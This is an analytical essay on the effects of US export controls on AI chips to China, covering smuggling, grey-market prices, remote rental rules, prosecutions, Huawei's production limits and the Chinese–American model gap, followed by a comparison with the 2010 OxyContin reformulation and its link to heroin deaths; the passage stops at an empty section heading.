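From April to July 2025, the H20 ban cut off a chip that Chinese firms had been buying lawfully in bulk. If smugglers make up for lost lawful supply, grey-market sales should have risen in April and fallen in July.

The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China illegally during the three-month ban on H20 sales. One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million of it. Epoch AI estimates that $1 billion worth of these chips had the computing power of about 44,000 H100s. Between the H20's launch in 2024 and the ban, Chinese firms had imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, or at least 14,000 a month. At that rate, the ban kept out the equivalent of at least 41,000 H100s. On these figures, smugglers brought in about as much computing power as the ban removed.

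That does not mean the ban caused the smuggling. Some of it would have happened anyway, and there is no comparable figure for the months before April. The most sought-after smuggled chip was the B200, a Blackwell model far stronger than the H20, which had only just become available in quantity. American prosecutors date the first B200 diversions in the Supermicro case to the same month as the ban, so a wave of B200 smuggling might have come in spring 2025 even if the H20 had stayed on sale. Epoch AI found that smuggling rose between 2024 and 2025, but this can't show whether the ban was responsible, because its model assumes larger sellers during the ban.

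When the US allowed H20 sales again in July, demand for grey-market chips appeared to fall, which is consistent with buyers having used smuggled chips in place of legal ones. But the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports, so legal sales did not really resume, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the grey market recovered. It also did not report monthly prices, only that resale prices in its cases were often 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charged. The episode is better evidence of smugglers' capacity, because it suggests they could move about 15,000 H100-equivalents a month within weeks of buyers losing a legal alternative.

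### What Chinese buyers pay

In one of Epoch AI's earlier cases, chips with a manufacturer's price of about $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another, $180 million worth sold for $230 million. Mark-ups have since become much larger. Prices for a later product, a server with eight B300 chips, are easier to track, although the American price used for comparison differs between reports.

| Date | Price in China | American price | Ratio |
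|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $589,000 | $400,000 | 1.5 |
| June 2026 | $1.1 million | $400,000 | 2.8 |
| Late November 2026 | $3 million | $550,000 | 5.5 |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 2.5 to 3.9 |

The first two rows come from Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, which relays the Financial Times, and the third from Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. The last comes from a South China Morning Post article reposted by Freedom Bunker, *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026). *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports asking prices as high as $3.4 million. All of these prices are traders' quotes, and people who know the business warned that many online sellers are middlemen or scammers. The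 American price also seems to have risen, so some of the increase in China may reflect a worldwide shortage.

The 2025 prices fit the theory of illegal markets quite well. Investigators usually discover chip smuggling after the goods have arrived, so sellers rarely lose their stock, and the risk premium mostly covers the cost of avoiding enforcement and the expected penalty. American law allows a civil fine of twice the transaction's value. A seller who expected a one in four chance of paying it would need to add 50 per cent to the price to cover the fine. Many smugglers live beyond the reach of American courts and expect to pay much less, but they also have to pay for shell companies and brokers.

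The risk of being penalized cannot explain a price four times the American one, because at the same odds, and ignoring avoidance costs, the penalty would have to be 12 times the value of the goods. Most of the late 2026 premium probably comes from scarcity and goes to whoever already holds servers, as in a shortage of drug precursors. One trader claimed that people in the business were earning about $15 million a month. Profits that large should attract new smugglers and bring the price back down, unless the routes have closed.

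The November rule did not cause most of the increase. Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, gave a price of $2.8 million in its headline on 9 November, a week before BIS released the rule. By then Nvidia had told its cloud partners to rent at least 51 per cent of their capacity to customers outside China, and prosecutors had charged people in the Supermicro case in March. Either could have cut supply, but Chinese demand was also growing, and the price alone does not show how much each contributed.

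Rental prices are slightly better evidence of the rule's own effect. According to Freedom Bunker, the rent for a B300 in China rose by nearly 10 per cent after mid-November, while the American rate fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. A worldwide surge in demand would have pushed both up. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of B300s went on sale after the rule. These changes are consistent with the rule leaving fewer chips for Chinese users and more for everyone else, though the price data cover only a few weeks.

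At four times the price, a Chinese company with a fixed budget can buy a quarter as many chips. Even at that price, servers may soon run out. The Shenzhen resellers reported long delays, and one trader expected existing stock to last two or three months.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, most Chinese firms had little reason to pay smugglers' prices, because they could rent the same chips in another country. At the American rental rate, $3 million would rent eight B300s continuously for about six years, probably longer than they would be worth using.

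Renting computing time to Chinese companies from data centres in third countries looked lawful. The October 2023 rule barred exports of chips to those countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not say whether selling that entity computing time counted. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill giving it power over remote access, which suggests BIS doubted that it already had that power. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule covered renting all along. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules this claim, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls it contestable. If BIS is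 right, data centres that followed the common reading of the law for three years were breaking it.

Good figures for how much computing Chinese firms obtained this way are hard to find. After the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, far above what their economies would suggest, but some of those chips were for local use and some went on to China. Megaspeed gives a sense of the possible scale. Nvidia counted about 86,000 of its processors at the company's sites. If the mix of models matched that of the processors Megaspeed allegedly lost track of, they amounted to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or 29 per cent of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. Chinese customers probably did not rent all of that computing, but Megaspeed named the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of its main partners.

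The new rule applies when a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, gives Chinese firms access to more than a set amount of processing power. The National Law Review puts this limit at 758 H100s or 223 B300s, enough for a modest research cluster but far too few to train a leading model. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what online shoppers see, and does not cover chips inside the United States. Sellers must now find out who their customers' customers are, and if a data centre refuses to tell them, the law presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use.

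The controls on rented computing should be easier to enforce than the ban on shipping chips. A data centre stays in one place, needs a steady supply of new chips, and belongs to a company with a lot to lose. Rented computing also stops when the contract ends, whereas a smuggled server keeps running. Ten days after BIS released the rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. But owners who lose Chinese tenants and want to sell their chips quickly could supply smugglers. The licence requirement for the five countries should make this harder because it covers resale and transfers within them.

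### Prosecutions and inspections

GZERO Media (2026) counts about six chip-smuggling cases brought by the Justice Department. A criminal violation can carry up to 20 years in prison. The quantities of smuggled chips that the government has established so far are small. In one case, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

The largest case is still before the courts. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The prosecutors allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 through a front company and a chain of brokers. According to the indictment, the defendants used a hairdryer to move labels and serial numbers onto non-working dummy servers, which they showed to inspectors in place of the shipped ones. One defendant allegedly posed as an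 assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 of them, leaving some 50,000 unaccounted for, though Epoch AI says it is possible that none of these went to China. C4ADS found that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. The Justice Department has been investigating Megaspeed, which faces no charges. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The US government put it on a trade blacklist in late November 2026, more than two years after investigators began looking into it, by which time it already had its chips.

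Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that he believed smugglers were taking servers with Nvidia chips into China, the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026) reports. He denied that the company had knowingly diverted anything and said it had found no proof against Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him blaming "our customers' customers' customer".

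*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they knew that the buyer meant to divert the goods. A company may not deliberately avoid finding out, but a long chain of distributors and small resellers makes it easy not to know. Foreign resellers are also liable under American law, though arresting them requires help from the country where they live. Taiwan has begun to act on its own, and in August 2026 its authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 servers worth roughly $40 million. Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship American AI chips since July 2025 (Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, 2025). The United States evidently did not think this was enough, because it added Malaysia to its own licence list anyway.

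Inspections to catch smuggling are weak in practice. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept visits, but local sales staff, who earn more when they sell more, often carry them out. Epoch AI counts one $120 million order as diverted even though it was large enough to trigger an Nvidia inspection. BIS has few people to do inspections, and its technology is outdated. Avellar and Grunewald think even the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS in 2027 would not fill the gap, and they suggest that BIS use accredited private auditors. They rate in-person visits as highly effective if inspectors check the credentials of whoever meets them and test whether the machines run. They would reserve these visits for risky exports because each one takes so much work.

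### Checking where a chip is

A cheaper check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip could be. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a built-in key, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least about 38 milliseconds to reply to a server there over fibre. The chip's owner cannot make the signal travel faster, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because ordinary network delays could explain it.

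A timing check would have helped with the dummy servers, since a replica has no working chip to respond. It cannot track chips in transit or in a warehouse, though, and a smuggler who doesn't need Nvidia's support can keep a server offline. The missing response would be a warning, but somebody would still have to investigate it. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend using timing to decide which sites need a video check or a visit. Even an imperfect check could reveal violations months earlier than a criminal investigation does.

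Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software able to indicate which country a chip is in, but the feature is optional. The company has opposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips and oblige companies to report diversion. The bill has support from both parties and gained momentum from a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. In late November Reuters reported that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill, which was expected to pass in December. The Senate committee is also still looking into how the Commerce Department handled Nvidia's exports. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

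## What the chip controls did to Chinese AI

Smuggling and rented computing replaced part of the computing power that US chip controls took away from Chinese companies. The remaining effect should be visible in how much computing power those companies have, the chips China makes for itself, and how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. The controls seem to have had a large effect on the chips and a much smaller one on the models.

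### China's share of the world's computing power

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, adds up the AI computing that Chinese firms get through all channels. Its median estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The median is about 14 per cent of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI had counted worldwide.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | Share of China's total |
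|---|---|---|
| Rented from data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |

The largest entry, rented chips, is also the least certain, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Signal delay between China and the data centre is a weak reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that Chinese firms can use these chips for large training runs. During training the chips mostly exchange data with one another, and the engineers can wait a fraction of a second for a reply. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad, which a reader of the article mentioned, are a likelier obstacle. If the estimate is roughly right, the American rule of November 2026 on rented computing targets more than a third of China's supply.

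Excluding the rented chips, ChinaTalk's figures put about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, or 9 per cent of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China since 2022, and 72 per cent in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025 at just over 5 per cent and falling, but it leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk took many of its import and production figures from Epoch AI, so these estimates are not fully independent.

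Two other checks are more independent. A second ChinaTalk writer worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese models would need for training and for serving users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million, though he admits to a lot of guesswork. A speech on a Chinese government website, cited by another reader, put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 8-bit, so the total is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the official meant 16-bit, or 800,000 if he or she meant 8-bit.

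Estimates of what China would hold without controls are much rougher. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and the other countries newly under licence rules had been providing 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. A similar share of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would be 4 to 5 million, more than twice what China seems to have at home. This overstates the loss somewhat, because Nvidia's figure included other countries. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that if the United States exported no chips, it would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. With unlimited exports of the H200, the ratio might fall to 1.2.

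Money also limits what China buys. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest American developers. Even without the controls, the Chinese firms would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals. But servers sell in China for several times the American price, so the firms would have bought more than they did if the controls had not restricted supply.

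### Why China can add chips quickly and stay behind

Reports of huge new data centres in China and of a persistent shortage there can both be true, because the whole market is growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Suppose the world buys 10 million H100-equivalents one year and 25 million the next, and that 72 per cent goes to the United States and 10 per cent to China in both years. China's purchases rise from 1 million to 2.5 million. The American lead rises from 6.2 million to 15.5 million, although the ratio between the two countries' purchases stays the same.

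Training a large model also requires the chips to be in the same place. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American one, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may be unused, partly because state-owned firms run many data centres badly. It suggests that the controls may have contributed to this by convincing officials that chips were precious, which led firms to buy them for political reasons, but it concedes that the evidence for this is weak. If the reports are even half right, better management could give China as much extra computing power as several years of smuggling.

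### What holds back Huawei and SMIC

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, called Ascend, and SMIC, a partly state-owned manufacturer, makes most of the newer ones. In 2018, before it restricted AI chips, the United States began pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling SMIC an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML makes these machines. One expert argues in AI Frontiers that with EUV machines SMIC would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC of Taiwan. China's later success in simpler chips makes this plausible.

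SMIC instead uses older machines, which have to print a fine pattern in several passes. Epoch AI reports that its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use. Huawei can compensate with larger pieces of silicon, called dies, but defects make large dies expensive. If defects fall at random with density *D*, the share of dies of area *A* that work is about

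yield = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI assumes that 70 per cent of Huawei's phone chips, which measure 137 square millimetres, are usable. At the same defect density, only 18 per cent of dies would work at 665 square millimetres, the size of those in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025. At 400 square millimetres, 35 per cent would work. Huawei's new Ascend 950 uses two dies of about that size.

Memory is now the tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle, and three firms in South Korea and the United States make nearly all of it. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but Chinese buyers had stockpiled about 13 million units in the preceding months. Huawei still depends on that stock and on smuggling, according to Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026.

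| Memory in Huawei's 2026 AI chips | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s. The Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

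Huawei looks better by other measures. If the stronger version of its 950 chip sells for about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 for $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two offer the same memory speed per dollar, though the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Memory speed matters most when a trained model is answering users, so Huawei's chips are more useful for running models than for training them. Huawei also links up to 8,192 chips into one system, against Nvidia's 72, but it hasn't published the figures that would show how well such a system performs.

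Software is another weakness. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also attributes a delay in DeepSeek's next model to Huawei's chips.

### Forecasts of Chinese output

In 2025 the US Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI later put the figure at about 800,000. A teardown of Huawei's 910C chip found dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. AI Frontiers reports that a shell company illegally obtained more than 2 million TSMC dies for Huawei, enough for up to a million 910Cs at two dies each. The forecast was too low mainly because it underestimated Huawei's foreign supplies. SMIC's factories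 were a smaller factor.

The Chinese government planned for domestic firms to supply 70 per cent of the chips China uses by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30 per cent, according to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* by CSIS, an American think tank. In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was aiming for more than 70 per cent self-sufficiency by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, another think tank, told The Cipher Brief that this was not credible for the most advanced chips.

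Epoch AI expects the stockpiled high-bandwidth memory to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply, its output would rise only to about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. By then the main problem would be the weakness of its chips. Huawei plans to get around SMIC's limits by stacking layers of circuits, but its first stacked AI chip is due in 2030, and Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028.

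### How far Chinese models trail

The gap between Chinese and American AI models is much smaller than the gap between the two countries' chips. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated from its own tests that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

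Chinese models seem to be catching up faster when the gap is measured in test scores rather than months. The website *US vs China*, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, gives a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the top American and Chinese models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. But test scores have a ceiling. If the leading model goes from 85 to 96 and the follower from 60 to 93, the gap shrinks from 25 points to 3, even if the follower is still eight months behind. Measured in months, the gap has moved up and down without clearly closing.

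It is puzzling that a country with a seventh of the computing power trails by only seven or eight months. Suppose, purely for illustration, that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A developer with a seventh of the leader's computing would then need

ln 7 / ln 3 = 1.8 years

to match the leader's present model, about three times the measured lag. One likely reason is that the leading labs' training runs differ by much less than the national totals, because American companies spread their chips over several competing models and use many of them to serve customers. Chinese developers also learn from published research and can distil American models.

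The chip shortage probably limits Chinese companies more in running finished models than in training them. After DeepSeek released R1, its best-known model, in January 2025, it had to restrict access to the service that lets other companies use its models, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. A Tencent executive also complained of shortages that year. Even when the gap in test scores is small, the gap in how many people can use the models can therefore be large.

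### What DeepSeek's efficiency shows

DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's similar o1 model, and DeepSeek had apparently spent far less. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how this encouraged the argument that chip controls are mistaken because developers no longer need large numbers of the newest chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a version of this argument, accepting that the controls limit Chinese computing but holding that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint.

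The best-known cost figure, about $5.6 million, is for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. It assumes a rent of $2 an hour for the 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips that DeepSeek reported. The figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, so it is a poor guide to what a rival starting from scratch would need to spend.

Nvidia built the H800 to satisfy the October 2022 rules, which limited the speed of the connections between chips. It did arithmetic about as fast as the H100. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms bought about 116,000 H800s before the United States banned their sale to China in October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers found ways to work with the slow connections. That is good evidence against the effectiveness of the 2022 rules, but much weaker evidence about the later rules, which also limited how fast the chips could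 do arithmetic. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was chip bans, not money.

DeepSeek published much of its work, so American companies can use the same efficient methods on many more chips. Chatham House is right that controls cannot keep China below a fixed level of AI ability for long. Its case is weaker for the most advanced models, which Rasser thinks require both efficiency and computing power.

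### The H200: permission with a charge

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip far stronger than any it could lawfully sell in China at the time. The following month BIS began to review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, exports to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the US government collected a 25 per cent tariff when they passed through the United States. It probably used an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

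The tariff resembles the tax that Becker and colleagues prefer to a ban. Smugglers in 2025 were often charging 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so lawful sellers could have paid the tariff and still undercut them. But the tariff was too small to limit purchases much. At an elasticity of −0.5, a 25 per cent price rise cuts the quantity bought by about 11 per cent. The tariff mainly raised money, and any real limit on Chinese computing had to come from the cap and the licences. Tang and Tran (2026) conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the sales would help Chinese firms make up for their shortage of computing in the short term.

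Between December 2025 and May 2026 the US government licensed the sale of nearly 900,000 AMD and Nvidia chips to China, but very few arrived. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress there had so far been "minimal exports" of Nvidia's H200s (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August Reuters reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026).

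The Chinese government was holding the chips back. Its regulators had already banned purchases of two weaker Nvidia chips, including the H20, in autumn 2025, according to IFP. CSIS reports that officials then told companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary". Beijing licensed H200 imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter.

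An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the stranded chips had about two thirds as much computing power as Huawei's expected output for 2026. They also had nearly as much as Epoch AI's central estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of the H200 and related chips for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips, far fewer than were supposedly in Hong Kong. Some of the Hong Kong chips may belong to intermediaries or be for orders Nvidia had not yet counted as sales, or one of the figures may be wrong.

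On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's new interim chief executive, said that the company no longer shipped H200 chips to China. She also told CNBC that it no longer shipped them anywhere, according to Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*. The H200 was ageing by then, so the halt may have had little to do with China, though news reports treated it as a possible end to the arrangement between Washington and Beijing. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), pointed out that China had largely refused deliveries before the halt.

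Demand for American chips persisted under Beijing's import rules. *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* reports that a server with eight H200s sold for about $900,000 in late October, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules still allow, for over $35 billion. For these companies, Beijing's rules added a second supply restriction to Washington's. Washington had hoped that sales would keep China dependent on American chips and deny Huawei customers, but Beijing gave up a large amount of computing power in the short term to secure customers for Huawei.

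### Did the controls buy time or build a rival?

David Feith of the Hudson Institute argues that the controls worked. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. McGuire argues on similar grounds in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Washington should keep the controls. Rasser thinks the controls bought time, and that their value depends on how the United States uses it.

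CSIS argues that the controls have mainly sped up China's development of its own chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing had spent years urging Chinese companies to buy Chinese products, but they mostly preferred foreign ones, which were better, until the controls threatened to cut off their supply. Chinese firms supplied 10 to 15 per cent of the country's chipmaking equipment before the controls, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. CSIS also cites a forecast that Chinese companies would supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

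Domestic market share can mislead here, because cutting imports raises it automatically. If a country buys 20 domestic chips and 80 foreign ones, and controls cut the foreign chips to 20, the domestic share rises from 20 to 50 per cent even if domestic output stays the same. Part of the rise in the domestic share of China's AI chip market must come from this effect. The equipment figures are better evidence, since many firms' sales of American tools to China were still growing, but CSIS thinks most of the gains were in tools for older kinds of chip.

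History offers some support for the idea that cutting off a supply leads to innovation. When the American Civil War deprived British mills of southern cotton, they had to use poorer cotton from India, and the economist Walker Hanlon showed in 2015 that inventors responded with machinery suited to it. Réka Juhász found in 2018 that the parts of Napoleon's empire that war and blockade protected best from British competition built more mechanised cotton-spinning capacity, and that the effect lasted for decades. China now has a similar mixture of denied supplies and protected producers, and its engineers are also concentrating on what they can still get. Huawei's stacking plan, for example, relies on bonding machines that American rules mostly don't cover. But French spinners were adopting machines already common in Britain, and nobody outside ASML has yet mass-produced an EUV machine.

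Research on the current controls has looked mainly at American firms. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that when the US government restricted sales to some Chinese customers, American suppliers also dropped other Chinese customers the rules did not cover. This gave Chinese suppliers an opening, but the economists did not measure whether those suppliers became more innovative.

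Researchers could separate the two readings by comparing the range and quality of what Chinese firms can make, before and after 2022, between chips and tools that the controls cover and similar ones that they do not. A crude version of this comparison favours the view that controls slowed China down. China has built about half of the world's capacity for older kinds of chip, which the controls mostly leave alone, but makes only a few per cent of advanced AI chips. But advanced chips are harder to make with or without controls. Chinese buyers of older chips also switched to domestic suppliers for fear of future rules, so the controls helped the comparison group, which would make the damage to advanced chips look greater than it was.

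Memory will be a cleaner test of whether the controls created a strong competitor. Huawei's output has so far relied on foreign parts bought before the rules or smuggled past them, and most of the stockpile should be gone by the end of 2026. If Huawei makes far more than 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese memory, the case that the controls did create one will be much stronger than it is now. So far they seem to have set China back several years in chips but only months in models.

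## The 2010 reformulation of OxyContin

Chinese firms responded to the chip controls partly by making more chips themselves. In contrast, when the American drug company Purdue Pharma changed its painkiller OxyContin in 2010, it was the pill's only legal maker and withdrew the old version everywhere at once. No rival producer could fill the gap, so the people who took the drug had to do most of the adjusting.

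OxyContin is a pill containing oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine. Purdue introduced the pill in 1996, and by 2010 its annual sales exceeded $3 billion. Each pill releases a large dose over 12 hours, but people could get the whole dose at once by crushing it. In April 2010 the Food and Drug Administration approved a version that is hard to crush or dissolve. On 5 August Purdue stopped shipping the old pill, without telling the public, and four days later it began shipping only the new one, at about the same price. The new pill gave the same relief to patients who swallowed it as directed, but people who had become dependent on crushed pills still wanted opioids.

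### Comparing states by earlier misuse

Purdue changed the pill in every state on the same day, so no state can serve as a comparison group. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) instead compares states by how common OxyContin misuse was in surveys from 2004 to 2009. The rate ranged from 0.26 per cent of people aged 12 and over in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. Any effect of the new pill should have been larger in states like Rhode Island, where misuse had been more common.

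Misuse fell further where it had been more common. Each percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with a fall of 0.8 points between 2008–09 and 2012–13, but only 0.4 points when measured from the mid-2000s, so the size of the fall depends a lot on the starting year.

Before 2010, heroin deaths were at almost the same level, and on the same trend, in states with high and low OxyContin misuse. Afterwards they diverged, and by 2013 each percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people a year. Misuse fell by 0.8 points for each point of earlier misuse, which gives the headline estimate of 3.1 more deaths per 100,000 for each point by which misuse fell. Earlier misuse typically differed between states by only 0.23 points, which corresponds to about 0.6 extra deaths per 100,000, more than half the national heroin death rate of 2008–09.

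The national heroin death rate doubled between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues calculate that it would have risen by only 21 per cent without the reformulation, which would make the new pill responsible for as much as 80 per cent of the increase. The 21 per cent figure is an extrapolation to a state where nobody misused OxyContin, and the data include no such state.

At about the same time, states were setting up databases to monitor prescriptions, and Florida was closing "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids to almost anyone. The result held when the economists controlled for these policies and when they left Florida out. Misuse of OxyContin predicted the rise in heroin deaths, but misuse of painkillers in general did not. This is good evidence that the cause was specific to OxyContin.

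The evidence on total overdose deaths is less precise. In the more exposed states, deaths from prescription opioids alone seem to have fallen somewhat, while deaths involving synthetic opioids such as fentanyl seem to have risen. For all drugs together, the main estimate is a rise of 1.3 deaths per 100,000 for each point of earlier misuse, but the standard error is 2.8, so the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 to a rise of about 7. Alpert and colleagues conclude that substitution completely undid the benefits. Their data show no sign of a net benefit in the first three years but cannot rule out a moderate one.

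### The month heroin deaths turned

Annual figures cannot show whether heroin deaths began to climb just after the reformulation or some months before it. Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used monthly and quarterly data. They tested every possible turning point between 2009 and 2011 and kept the one that fitted the data best. Oxycodone prescriptions started falling in August 2010, and heroin deaths started rising in September. None of the seven other opioids that the DEA tracks turned down in the same quarter. Survey reports of recreational painkiller use seem to have turned in the spring, slightly too early for the reformulation to explain, but those data are noisy.

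They also sorted states by how much oxycodone each had received and how many heroin deaths each already had, which they treated as a sign of how easy heroin was to find. Heroin deaths rose fastest in the states that were above the median on both. In those states the combined death rate from heroin and other opioids grew slightly faster after the reformulation, while in the other three groups it grew more slowly. The reformulation may therefore have prevented deaths in some states and caused them in others, depending on the local heroin market.

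Evans and colleagues conclude that, nationally, a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented. Like the other study, theirs found no detectable change in combined heroin and opioid deaths, which doesn't prove that the replacement was exactly one for one.

### When switching makes things worse

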